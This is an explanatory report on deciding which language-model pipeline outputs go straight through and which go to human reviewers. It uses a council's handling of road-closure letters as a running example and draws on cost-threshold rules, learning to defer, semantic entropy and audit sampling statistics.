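# Routing Language-Model Subtasks to Automated or Human Paths by How Much Their Answers Vary

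## The two paths and what it means for answers to converge

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to an instruction, or prompt. A language-model pipeline is a larger program that calls such a model several times to finish one job. Each call handles one step, or subtask, with its own input, instruction and output. The pipeline's builder has to decide which outputs a person should see before they are used, and one way is to predict how much the answers will vary. Where answers converge, the pipeline takes the direct path, which uses the model's output and has people check a sample afterwards. Where answers vary, it takes the option path, in which the model drafts several answers and people settle on one.

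The idea predates language models. Researchers have long studied classifiers with a reject option, which can abstain instead of predicting. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) describes "learning to defer" as the generalisation in which a system passes rejected inputs to an outside expert and learns together how to predict and when to hand over. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam et al., 2023) describes how crowdsourcing had already split jobs into pieces and compared several answers to the same piece.

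### Pipelines and subtasks

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which code sets the order of model calls in advance, from agents, in which the model directs its own steps. Routing is easier to picture in a workflow because the designer can list the subtasks beforehand.

Suppose a council receives 1,000 letters about a plan to close a road to through traffic. For each letter, the council's pipeline extracts the writer's postcode, labels the topics raised from a list of twelve, judges whether the objection is "reasonable" (yes or no), and drafts a reply.

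In existing software, many outputs of this kind never reach a person. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent programs call a model. It found that 48% of the outputs determine what the program does next or run as code, and 73% of those never reach a person.

### Why one prompt gives several answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score $z$ for every candidate token, and software turns the scores into probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives the usual formula, in which $T$ is the temperature, a setting the developer chooses:

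$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software then draws a token at random with these probabilities. Suppose the model must answer yes or no, and the scores are 2 for yes and 1 for no. At temperature 1, the answer is yes 73% of the time. With the same scores, it is yes 88% of the time at temperature 0.5, 62% at temperature 2, and always as the temperature approaches zero. A developer who runs the prompt twenty times at temperature zero and gets twenty yeses therefore cannot tell whether yes had a 99% or a 55% probability at temperature 1. To measure output variability, the developer has to sample at a higher temperature or read the probabilities directly.

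Even at temperature zero, a model can give different answers to the same prompt, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the other requests slightly change the arithmetic. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured this noise in four fairly small models. The noise changed token probabilities noticeably when they were between 0.1 and 0.9, and much less when they were near 0 or 1. It therefore matters mostly where the model was already split between tokens.

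A model's answer can also depend on how the question is worded. A busy officer may read "Is this objection reasonable?" and "Does the writer give a good reason?" as the same question, but a model may answer them differently, and another model may differ again. Resampling, rewording and switching models are separate tests. If a model gives the same answer every time to one prompt but changes it when the prompt is rephrased, a pipeline that only resamples will miss the change.

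Answers count as varying only when they differ in meaning. Two replies that apologise for the diversion in different words agree with each other, so some researchers use semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and then measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups.

### The direct path

The postcode step suits the direct path. The model returns a string, and code runs a format check to confirm that it fits the pattern of a British postcode, then a rule check to confirm that it appears in the letter. mySociety's *How can we tell when AI is actually the right tool* describes a real rule check. The civic-technology organisation wanted membership lists of parliamentary groups from dozens of websites and feared that a model would invent MPs, so its developers wrote code to confirm that each extracted name was on the relevant site. The council's pipeline sends any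 string that fails a check back to the model or to a person, and enters the rest in the database without anyone's approval.

Checks like these are common and often weak. Weng and colleagues compared the checks in each program with a list of conditions derived in a separate analysis, without access to the code. Although 82% of the call sites had checks both before and after the call, only 5.3% met every condition on their list. One coding tool, Codewhale, checked whether a reply contained code, then ran the code without checking whether anyone had approved running it. Writing "return one postcode only" in the prompt is not a check, because nothing happens if the model ignores it.

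After release, an officer spot-checks the outputs by comparing a random sample with the letters. If the officer checks 60 of the 1,000 postcodes and finds no mistakes, a true error rate of 5% is unlikely, because it would give a clean sample only about one time in twenty ($0.95^{60}\approx 0.046$). A rate of 1% would give a clean sample more than half the time.

Correction should extend beyond the sampled items. In *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), researchers hand-checked a random 20% of the verdicts that models had given in tests of a neuroimaging platform and agreed with 261 of the 272. The eleven disagreements were all small differences of severity on one type of task. When errors cluster like that, fixing only those eleven leaves the same errors in the unchecked 80%, so the sensible correction is to change the instruction for that task and run it again. The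 sample included only twelve items from another task type, so finding no errors among them is weak evidence that the unchecked items of that type are correct.

An overall agreement figure can hide large differences. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions. These figures use a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The council should therefore sample each subtask separately.

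The British government has announced something close to this path for Consult, its tool for sorting consultation responses by theme. *Government-built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, a press release from the technology ministry (DSIT), says major consultations will soon use the tool without officials reviewing each response. Officials will still review the themes.

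### The option path

The option path begins with several drafts, which have to differ in substance. Three calls to a model may return the same answer in different words. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues surveyed 107 papers on crowdsourcing workflows and chains of model calls. They concluded that designers have to build in variety more deliberately with models than with crowds, because a model's randomness is not the same as the diversity of a group of people. Designers can raise the temperature, use other models as well, or prompt the model to answer in different roles. For one of the council's letters, a useful set of drafts might be "reasonable, because the writer describes a concrete hardship" and "not reasonable, because the writer ignores the safety grounds for the closure".

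An officer then picks a draft, combines parts of several, or rejects them all. Rejecting them all has to be an option because every draft may rest on the same misreading. Finally, the officer records a reason.

The UK Department for Transport's consultation tool does part of this. *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes how several model runs each propose themes and a further step merges them into one list. Reviewers then edit this list rather than choosing between rival lists. After reading a random sample of responses, they reword, split, merge, add or delete themes, and they justify each final theme with a comment.

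Over time, the reasons officers record can also reduce the number of letters that take the option path. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found that clarifying a vague codebook (the written rules for labelling texts) raised agreement among human coders and between coders and models. If officers keep writing that a longer journey to hospital counts as a reasonable ground, the council can add that to the instruction, and some letters can move to the direct path. This increases agreement about how to apply the council's rule, though people may still dispute the rule itself.

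*Human Oversight and Appropriate Automation*, a course page from Aalto University, distinguishes the two human roles: "review checks quality, while approval preserves authority." A spot-check is review, while choosing among drafts is approval. Choosing may be worth the officer's time even when the first draft was fine, if the decision belongs to the council.

### Classifying a subtask before or after the model runs

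A designer can classify a subtask from its description alone, before any model call. Weng and colleagues sorted outputs by what the prompt asks for: writing a report is open-ended, extracting or condensing is grounded in the input, and choosing a label or score is bounded. This sorting adds no work per letter. But it groups the council's topic labels with its "reasonable" verdicts because both are choices from a fixed set, even though officers are far more likely to disagree about the verdicts.

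mySociety's rule does better on this example. It compares how expensive an answer is to produce without AI with how expensive it is to verify. An officer can say yes or no in a minute, while showing that the verdict is right could take a long argument. For work that is cheap to produce and expensive to verify, mySociety's advice is to get a human to do it.

The other time to choose a path is after the model has answered, by checking how much its sampled outputs vary. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes a protocol in which researchers run each item several times, under several prompts and on several models, and combine the results, usually by majority vote. Items with low agreement, near-ties or malformed outputs go to two people who judge them independently without seeing the model's output, and an adjudicator resolves any ties between them. With five samples,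 three wordings and three models, the council would pay for 45 calls per letter, or 45,000 for each subtask it tested this way.

That money pays for information about individual letters that no task description contains. Extracting a postcode is usually easy, but a letter that gives addresses for both the writer's home and shop has two postcodes, and the samples may split between them.

Shaikh studies a handover partway through an answer, from a small model to a stronger one. The paper warns that low entropy does not guarantee a correct answer, because a model can be confidently wrong. This warning applies to any routing signal (the number or label that decides the path) that comes from a model's own output. Where to set the threshold depends on what a review costs compared with a mistake.

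### Convergent models and convergent people

Answers can converge in two senses. A model's answers converge when repeated samples, reworded prompts or other models produce answers with the same meaning. People's answers converge when competent people with the same materials would give the same answer, and a question is convergent when this is true of it. A question is contested when competent, informed people give different answers that each can defend. Software can easily measure whether a model's answers converge, but the council needs to know whether people's answers would, and neither implies the other.

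Disagreement among models and disagreement among people often go together. Nakamura and colleagues gave the same codebooks to 13 models and three human coders (the authors themselves), on tasks from 14 political-science studies. The models disagreed more on the texts that also divided the coders. Without some correlation of this kind, output variability would be of little use for deciding where people are needed.

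The correlation can fail in either direction. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), human coders labelling features of rituals reached an average kappa of 0.573, while pairs of models reached only 0.233. A router that relied on agreement between models would have sent these questions to people, who agreed much more than the models did. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), two models labelling types of proposition reached 0.751 and two human annotators reached 0.450, though the humans labelled only 100 items and the models labelled the full corpus.

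Models can also converge on a different answer from the one people settle on. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosed what had gone wrong for students in mathematics tutoring dialogues. The models agreed with one another at 0.755 to 0.781, but with people's agreed labels at only 0.524 to 0.597. Their majority vote matched those labels at 0.568, no better than the best single model, because voting helps with errors that models make independently and these models made the same errors.

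The council's four subtasks look like this:

| Subtask | Allowed output | What code can check | Would competent officers agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract postcode | One string in postcode format | Pattern, and presence in the letter | Nearly always |
| Label topics | Any of twelve labels | Labels are on the list | Mostly, with disputes at the edges |
| Judge "reasonable" | Yes or no | The answer is yes or no | Often not |
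| Draft reply | Free text | Length, names, required wording | Many drafts would do |

Reviewers can disagree about which topic labels fit a response. In the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), two reviewers ended with identical themes for 65% of responses. Both had started from the tool's suggestions, so reviewers working unaided would probably have matched less often. The Department for Transport tolerates some error at this step because it reports themes as broad proportions, and it has its reviewers concentrate on the list of themes instead. Variation in replies is less harmful, because ten different drafts may all be acceptable.

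The third subtask has the tightest format of the four, with only two allowed outputs, compared with 4,096 possible combinations of topic labels. Its content is also the most contested. Suppose a letter reads: "The closure adds twelve minutes to my drive to my mother's care home, and nobody asked us." One officer calls the objection reasonable because the hardship is real and specific. Another calls it unreasonable because the letter does not address the accidents that prompted the closure. Both have read the letter properly, but they disagree about what "reasonable" requires, which the instruction does not define.

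Suppose the model answers "no" in all twenty samples, but people disagree about the answer. The format check passes, the routing signal shows complete agreement, and the verdict goes out on the direct path. This is called human-only disagreement. It can arise through ambiguity collapse, where the model picks one meaning for a term that has several legitimate ones. A spot-check by one officer may miss it, because an officer who reads the term the same way as the model will mark the verdict correct.

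Two officers who judged the letter separately, without seeing the model's answer, could reveal the split. The strategy-research protocol includes such a pair, but they receive only the items on which the models disagreed, so they would not see this letter. PlanAI, a tool that English planning authorities have tested on consultation responses, avoids the problem because it summarises what residents wrote and, according to MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), does not make recommendations or weight views.

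## What theory says about when to send a subtask to a person

The council could have an officer read every output or none of them. Most theorists who have studied the choice treat review as a trade of a person's time for a lower chance of error, which is worthwhile for only some items.

### The cost of an error against the cost of a review

The oldest result comes from pattern recognition. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) showed that a program that may decline to label an item should decline whenever its chance of being wrong is above a fixed threshold. No other rule with the same error rate declines fewer items.

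Costs set the threshold. Suppose the model's answer is wrong with probability $p$, a wrong answer costs $L$, and handing the item over costs $c$. Using the answer then costs $pL$ on average, so the program should hand over when $pL$ is more than $c$. Reviewers also make mistakes. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, therefore adds the probability $r$ that the answer is still wrong after review. Review is the cheaper choice when

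$$pL > c + rL, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{c}{L} + r.$$

Suppose a wrong postcode costs the council £50 to put right, a review costs £4, and reviewers get 5% of items wrong. Review is then worth its cost when the chance of error is above 4/50 + 0.05, or 13%. If a postcode has a 10% chance of being wrong, using it directly costs £5 on average and reviewing it costs £6.50, so it should take the direct path. At a 20% chance of error, using it directly costs £10 and review still costs £6.50, so it should go to a reviewer. With perfect reviewers, the threshold would fall to 8%. If a wrong postcode cost only £4, review would always cost more than using the postcode directly.

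Different mistakes on the same subtask can need different thresholds for review. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon on a given day. They assigned a penalty of 100 to a missed warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to an expert's review. If the expert is always right, a prediction of "safe" should go to the expert when it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, and a prediction of "too warm" when that chance is more than 33%.

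Agreement across samples is only a clue to the probability of error that the rule needs. When 18 of 20 samples agree, the model might be wrong 2% of the time or 40%. A developer can find out by labelling some items by hand and counting the errors at each level of agreement, which is called calibration. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) applies Chow's rule to a model that writes database queries. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one loses λ points and a withheld one scores 0, so the agent should answer only if its chance of being right is at least λ/(1+λ). If λ is 9, the threshold is 90%. The developers calibrate the probability before applying the threshold. This matters because Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, as Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) showed in *Multiple Reject Thresholds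 for Improving Classification Reliability*. They proposed a separate threshold for each class.

A more elaborate signal may not help. Yu and colleagues trained a second model to predict the first one's errors from six kinds of evidence. It ranked risky days slightly better than plain confidence did (0.889 against 0.869, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But it cost 0.567 units a day, against 0.416 for Chow's rule, and sent 44% of days to review instead of 31%. The second model had to detect risks as small as 1% after training on only 1,195 days.

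### What learning to defer adds

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every handover, but a reviewer may be excellent on some items and poor on others. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced the fixed penalty with the reviewer's expected loss on each item, and called the result learning to defer. They proved that the older approach is the special case in which the reviewer's loss is constant. In their example, a model is bad at spotting a non-pigmented form of melanoma. If the doctor is even worse at spotting it, the model should answer those cases itself, even when its confidence is low.

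Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the rule for the case where all errors cost the same and review itself is free. The system should defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model:

$$\max_y P(Y=y\mid x)\;\le\; P(M=Y\mid x).$$

Here $x$ is the item, $Y$ is its true label, and $M$ is the expert's answer. If the model assigns 70% probability to its answer, it keeps the item when the expert has a 60% chance of being right and hands it over when the expert has an 80% chance.

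They also argue for training the model and the deferral rule together. Suppose the data contain two groups. The expert handles the larger one perfectly, and the model is too simple to fit both. The model fits neither group if it is trained alone, but training it with the deferral rule lets it specialise in the smaller group and leave the rest to the expert. In 200 simulated trials of this kind, joint training beat separate training by 6.4 percentage points on average.

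A council that rents a commercial model usually cannot retrain it, so it can learn only the deferral rule, and the advantage of doing that is less certain. Yu and colleagues adapted two learning-to-defer methods to their fixed river model, and both cost more than twice as much per day as Chow's rule.

Combining a model with a reviewer can also make a system less fair than either is alone. Mozannar and Sontag tested this on tweets, using a simulated reviewer who was equally accurate on tweets in African-American English and on other tweets. The gap between the two groups in how often harmless tweets were wrongly flagged was 0.226 for the model, 0.03 for the reviewer, and 0.449 for a system that chose between them by comparing their confidence. The council should therefore compare groups of letter-writers on the outputs after routing.

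Two extensions suit an office with several staff. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) lets the expert's reliability change over time, so the rule compares the model with the expert's current performance. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) give a rule that selects both the expert and any extra information to buy for them, based on expected loss plus fee. A junior officer who has the road's accident record might be a better choice than a senior officer without it.

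### How reliable the whole system can be

Coverage, $C$, is the share of items the system handles automatically, and selective risk, $s$, is the error rate among them. If reviewers are right on a share $h$ of the items they receive, the reliability of the whole system is

$$R = C(1-s) + (1-C)h.$$

In one of Mozannar and Sontag's image-labelling tests, the model labelled 51.67% of the images itself with 99.2% accuracy, and the whole system was 96.29% accurate. Solving for $h$, the human's accuracy on the deferred images, gives about 93%. The simulated human, built from real people's labels, averaged 95.22% over all images, so the deferred images were harder than usual for people too. Using a reviewer's accuracy on typical items in the formula is therefore too optimistic.

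$R$ is a weighted average of the model's accuracy on accepted items and the reviewers' accuracy on the rest, so it always lies between the two. If reviewers are more accurate than the model, $R$ cannot exceed their accuracy. Suppose the model is right on 92% of the topic labels it keeps and officers are right on 95% of those they review. The system is then right 92.6% of the time at 80% coverage, 93.5% at 50% coverage, and 95% if officers review everything. If the council needs 97%, more review will not be enough at these accuracies. *READY or Not*, a 2026 framework for business agents, starts from such a target and plots how much review each system needs to meet it.

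A system can get past the ceiling by combining the model's and the person's information instead of choosing between them. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which the model and the expert each see half of the relevant information. Every rule for choosing between them is right half the time, but a predictor that receives both the model's signal and the expert's information does better. In the council's case, an officer could add a missing fact to the letter's file and let the model answer again.

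Review can also lower accuracy. Yu and colleagues show that it helps only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on the items sent for review. In their river test, the model was right on 93.05% of the days sent for review, and the system was 92.7% accurate overall without review. A simulated reviewer who was right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy to 91.3%, and one who was right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%. Real reviewers' accuracy has to be measured in experiments, and they may make more errors than the 5% in the postcode example.

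Selective risk depends on how well the routing signal finds the errors. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the relation. If a share $\pi$ of all answers is wrong, and reviewing a share $b$ of them catches a share $q$ of the errors, the error rate among the unreviewed answers is

$$s=\pi\,\frac{1-q}{1-b}.$$

Suppose 10% of the council's topic labels are wrong and officers review 20% of the labels. If the signal used to select labels for review is useless, the reviewed labels contain 20% of the errors, and the error rate among the rest stays at 10%. If the reviewed labels contain 60% of the errors, the error rate among the rest falls to 5%.

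### Busy reviewers

The £4 price of a review applies only when an officer is available. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the queue that forms when experts are busy. Each item sent to an expert lengthens the wait for later ones, so the system should defer only when the expected cost of an error exceeds the review fee plus the cost of the future delay it causes. The threshold for deferring therefore rises and falls with the backlog.

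In a simple case of their model, a reviewer finishes one item per round with probability $\mu$. If each waiting item costs $w$ per round and no more arrive, clearing a queue of $b$ items costs $wb(b+1)/2\mu$ on average, so adding one more item costs $w(b+1)/\mu$. If waiting costs 10p a round and the officer has an even chance of finishing a letter in each round, adding a letter costs 20p when the queue is empty and £4 when 19 letters are waiting. The extra £4 doubles the price of a review and raises the threshold in the postcode example from 13% to 21%. An item with a 15% chance of error should therefore go to an idle officer, but not to one with 19 letters waiting.

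Yu and colleagues show that if the council is limited to a fixed number of reviews, it should use them on the items with the largest expected saving. Each further review then saves less than the one before. The same reasoning applies within a single item. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) splits the reviewing of about 3,400 machine-learning papers into ten aspects, such as novelty and clarity. In the simplest version of the method, people assess the aspects that matter most to the final score and remain most uncertain after the model's assessments. The method predicted the final scores about as well as full human review did, with 20–30% of the human input.

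Another way to relieve officers is to have a second model screen drafts first. According to the queueing model in *When to Screen, When to Bypass* (Lin and Zhang, 2026), this saves reviewers' time when they are scarce, because it removes bad drafts. But the screening model also rejects some good drafts, which the first model has to redo. If the first model is already at capacity, this rework crowds out new items and the whole system finishes less. When there are plenty of reviewers, it is better to skip the screening.

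### What spot-checks can detect

If a share $e$ of the outputs on the direct path is wrong, $n$ random spot-checks find at least one error with probability $1-(1-e)^n$. At an error rate of 1%, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding one. Lonkar gives the exact upper limit on the error rate after $n$ checks that find no errors, which at 95% confidence is $1-0.05^{1/n}$. For 300 checks, this is 0.99%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 2,995 checks without an error.

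These figures assume the checks are independent. Lonkar warns that invoices from one supplier share a template, so a program that misreads one may misread them all. Consultation letters have the same problem. If 200 of the 300 sampled letters are copies of one campaign letter, the officer learns little more than they would from 101 different letters.

They also assume that the officer fixes the sample in advance. If an auditor finds mistakes in one category and decides to check more of it, the plain formula is no longer valid. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) provides tests that remain valid in this case. The researchers applied them to a pipeline that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The pipeline agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across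 categories. The adaptive auditor shifted its checks towards the weak categories and needed fewer checks to detect the problem.

Too few checks can increase the total amount of human work. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) simulates a fraud team that automates decisions only where recent random audits give enough evidence that the risk is low. On one dataset, auditing 5% of automated decisions left people handling 27.0% of all cases, while auditing 10% reduced that to 23.2%. Auditing 30% raised it to 37.6% because the audits themselves added so much work. On two other datasets, low audit rates produced so little evidence that people had to review nearly every case.

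Random checks on the direct path can show how often confident answers are wrong. Reviewing only low-confidence items can't, even though most mistakes should be there. Suppose the samples disagree on 100 letters and agree on 900. Officers who read only the 100 can't tell whether the other 900 contain 9 errors or 90. Saketos and colleagues describe how a system that learns from its reviews can get stuck this way. After an early run of good luck at one confidence level, it stops sending such items to people and never receives the evidence that would correct it. Their algorithm assumes the worst about a confidence level until enough reviews have come back. Random checks are a simpler remedy, because they are as likely to select a confident answer as any other on the direct path.

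### Double-blind checks

Random checks do not solve the problem of contested questions. If the model's verdict is defensible, a fair-minded officer will approve it, even if they would have chosen the opposite. Officers who would have split 60/40 when judging the letters themselves could still approve every verdict in the sample.

*From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) reports an audit in which reviewers judged how a system had ranked evidence in 100 clinical cases. They found its top-ranked evidence relevant every time and its ranking reasonable 97.5% of the time. But in 38 of the 50 cases with two review records, the records differed on at least one judgment. Some of these differences may be trivial, since each record included several judgments, one of them a rating from 1 to 5.

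In a double-blind check, two officers judge the same letter without seeing the model's answer or each other's. If officers split 60/40 on a letter, the chance that the two disagree is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%. Suppose 5% of the items on the direct path are this contested and officers agree on all the others. Each double-blind check then has a 2.4% chance of finding a disagreement, and 124 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

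The table compares this with two cheaper checks, assuming also that the model always gives the majority answer.

| Type of check | Chance that one check reveals a difference | Checks for a 95% chance of at least one | Letters read |
|---|---|---|---|
| One officer approves or rejects the model's answer | 0%, if the officer approves any defensible answer | No number is enough | – |
| One officer answers blind, then compares with the model | 2.0% | 149 | 149 |
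| Two officers answer blind | 2.4% | 124 | 248 |

Using one officer working blind requires less reading, but any disagreement between that officer and the model looks like a model error. A second officer is worth the extra reading because the council then learns when its own staff disagree.

Real officers also make slips. If each misjudges 5% of clear yes-or-no items, two officers will disagree on 9.5% of those items by accident. About four in five of the disagreements in the sample would then be slips, so somebody has to sort the disagreements by cause. Lonkar suggests four categories: an annotator's mistake, ambiguous evidence, ambiguous labelling rules, and a source document that contradicts itself. The council could show each pair of officers both answers with their reasons. An officer who misread the letter will usually admit the mistake, while two who understand "reasonable" differently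 may both keep their answers.

### Missing knowledge and ambiguous questions

A model's answers can vary because a fact is unclear or because a criterion is open to interpretation, and the two cases call for different people. Suppose a model reads a smudged digit in one letter's postcode as 3 in 60% of samples and as 8 in the rest. It calls the objection in another letter reasonable in 60% of samples and unreasonable in the rest. Semantic entropy is 0.97 bits in both cases because it depends only on how the answers divide. A better scan or a phone call to the writer would reveal the postcode, but neither would establish what "reasonable" means.

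A developer can try to distinguish missing knowledge from ambiguity by changing one thing at a time. If the answers converge when the model receives more information, some knowledge was missing. If they converge only after someone defines a term, the question was ambiguous. Many items involve both. Two officers may disagree about the care-home letter partly because only one knows how many accidents the road has had. Both should see the accident record before anyone concludes that the question is contested.

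When a fact is missing, any competent person who can obtain it can answer the question, and the council can later mark the answer right or wrong. An ambiguous question needs someone entitled to decide it, and the option path is for such questions.

### Error when no answer is right

Every version of the cost rule uses the probability that an answer is wrong, which assumes that a right answer exists. Madras and colleagues define their losses against a true label, as do Mozannar and Sontag. Tan and colleagues treat human assessments as the truth. For a contested question, someone must first choose which human answer counts as true, and that choice can determine where the subtask is sent.

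Suppose the council defines the right verdict as the one most officers would give, and the model always gives that verdict while officers split 60/40. The model is then never wrong, and a randomly chosen officer is wrong 40% of the time. With the earlier prices, the cost rule's threshold is now 8% + 40%, or 48%, and the model's error rate never reaches it. Mozannar and Sontag's rule also keeps the letter with the model, because the officer looks less reliable. Both rules keep contested letters from officers because officers disagree about them. If the council instead treats one senior officer's answers as correct, the model's error rate measures how often it differs from that officer, and can change when someone else takes over the role.

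Lonkar proposes that where ambiguity cannot be removed, the correct label should be a set of answers or an explicit "ambiguous" mark. An answer then counts as an error only if it falls outside the set. This works well for draft replies but only partly solves the problem for verdicts. If the set includes both "reasonable" and "not reasonable", neither verdict can count as an error, so the letter takes the direct path.

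The missing term is the cost of letting a model make a choice that belongs to someone else. The council could estimate the probability $d$ that an informed officer would have decided differently, and the cost $K$ of settling the matter without one, such as appeals and lost trust. It would then use the option path when $dK$ exceeds the cost $c$ of an officer's time. With $d$ at 40%, $K$ at £50 and $c$ at £4, the expected cost of leaving the officer out is £20, five times the cost of asking. The formula has no term for an officer choosing the "wrong" defensible answer, though officers can still misread a letter.

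Both $K$ and $d$ are hard to obtain. $K$ is partly a political judgment. People can disagree where the model's samples do not, so the council cannot estimate $d$ from those samples and would have to use double-blind checks for each subtask. When a clearer instruction settles a letter, that letter has a right answer under the council's rule, and Chow's comparison of costs applies again.

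## Experiments on whether varying answers reveal wrong answers

The cost rule needs an estimate of how likely each answer is to be wrong. A pipeline that routes by output variability gets this estimate by assuming that a model's answers match when it can answer reliably and vary when it can't. Researchers have tested this assumption mostly on quiz, science and mathematics questions with answer keys. They found that varying answers are a good sign of error, but that matching answers are weaker evidence of correctness because models repeat many of their mistakes.

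### Five signals and what they need

Majority agreement is the simplest signal. The pipeline samples several answers to the same question, uses the most common one, and treats that answer's share of the samples as the confidence. Researchers call this kind of voting self-consistency. Semantic entropy uses the same samples but measures how much their meanings vary.

A developer can get a model's stated confidence by asking it for a percentage, or by showing it its own answer and asking whether the answer is true. If the developer can see token scores, the second method gives P(True), the probability of "True" when the only alternative is "False". If the score for "True" is 2 higher than the score for "False", P(True) is 88%.

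A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a question) and predicts whether the model's answer will be right. Researchers can also train a probe to predict semantic entropy, which avoids sampling several answers. The fifth signal is disagreement with a second model. The second model can answer the same question, or it can process the first model's answer while software records the probability it assigns to each token.

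| Signal | Extra work per item | Access needed | Marked answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority agreement | Several more answers | Text | For calibration |
| Semantic entropy | Several more answers, plus comparing their meanings | Text | For calibration |
| Stated confidence | One short call at most | Text, or token scores for P(True) | For calibration |
| Probe | Almost none | Internal activations | For training and calibration |
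| Second model answers | One or more answers | Text | For calibration |
| Second model reads the answer | One pass, with no writing | Second model's token probabilities | For calibration |

A council that rents a commercial model usually can't see its activations, which rules out probes.

### Computing semantic entropy

The calculation has three steps:

1. Draw $k$ answers to the same prompt at a temperature above zero.
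2. Group them by meaning. A small model trained to recognise entailment estimates whether one text implies another, and two answers belong together if each implies the other.
3. Take each group's share of the answers, $p_c$, and compute the entropy:

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$$

Suppose the council asks for the main reason behind an objection. The answer is the longer drive to a care home in seven of ten samples, the lack of consultation in two, and air pollution in one. The three groups contribute 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, so the entropy is 0.80 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It would be 0 if all ten answers matched and 2.30 if all ten differed. If the three minority answers had all been different, majority agreement would still be 70%, but the entropy would rise to 0.94.

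Farquhar and colleagues introduced the method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), refining an earlier measure. They designed it to detect confabulations, which are arbitrary wrong answers that change from one sample to the next. Their full version weights the groups by the model's probabilities for the answers, while the version above only counts the answers in each group.

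Grouping works poorly on long answers. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, asked a model for the capital of Australia. Several samples correctly named Canberra but added different invented details. A short answer doesn't imply the extra details in a long one, so the software put these samples in separate groups and reported nearly maximum entropy. The researchers fixed this by extracting a short final answer before grouping. A council that measured the entropy of whole draft replies would have the same problem.

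### How well agreement finds errors

Most of these studies report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect signal gives 1.

Pishehvar and colleagues used semantic entropy to decide when to pass a question from a small model to one about twelve times its size. They drew ten samples from the small model for each of 250 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. Entropy detected the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.871. Sending the 56% of questions with the highest entropy to the large model gave 52.8% accuracy, compared with 43.5% for sending a random 56% and 48.4% for sending all of them. Routing by entropy beat using the large model alone because the small model correctly answered some questions that the large one got wrong.

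Most of the paper is about how such results can mislead. In an earlier test on artificial arithmetic problems, entropy had scored 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs. Multiplying the number of digits by the number of operations did about as well (0.839 and 0.830) without calling any model, so entropy had mostly reflected problem length. On GSM8K, the number of steps in the worked solution scored only 0.649, so entropy added information beyond length there. The council could similarly test whether a letter's length predicts errors as well as the variation among ten samples does.

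Researchers can also test a signal against the wrong target. Entropy was better at predicting that the small model was wrong (0.871) than that the large model would be right instead (0.734), because both models fail on the hardest questions. Some benchmarks also leave little room for routing to improve accuracy. On the artificial problems, even a perfect router would have beaten the large model by only 2.1 points. Results from small samples are unreliable too. A pilot with 15 items gave an AUROC of 0.929, and drawing fresh answers to one set of 96 items changed the AUROC by almost 0.04.

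The last mistake is to ignore the cost of sampling, which applies to every item. With ten samples and a large model twelve times as expensive as the small one, routing cost 16.7 units per question, compared with 12 for using the large model on everything. Five samples detected errors about as well (0.865) and reduced the cost to 11.6. The saving matters less to the council because an officer's £4 review costs far more than ten short model calls.

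In *When to Vote, When to Rewrite*, Lin, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that uses less computation on mathematics problems. The model answers twice, and the pipeline accepts the answer if the two match. If they differ, it draws another pair. If that pair differs too, the model rewrites the problem in simpler words and solves the new version once. To test whether disagreement chose the right problems, the researchers also assigned problems to routes at random, keeping the number on each route the same. Average accuracy over three benchmarks was 79.3% with the disagreement rule and 72.6% with random assignment. The rule sends hard problems to another attempt by the same model, so the experiment shows that disagreement finds problems worth extra effort, whether from a model or a person.

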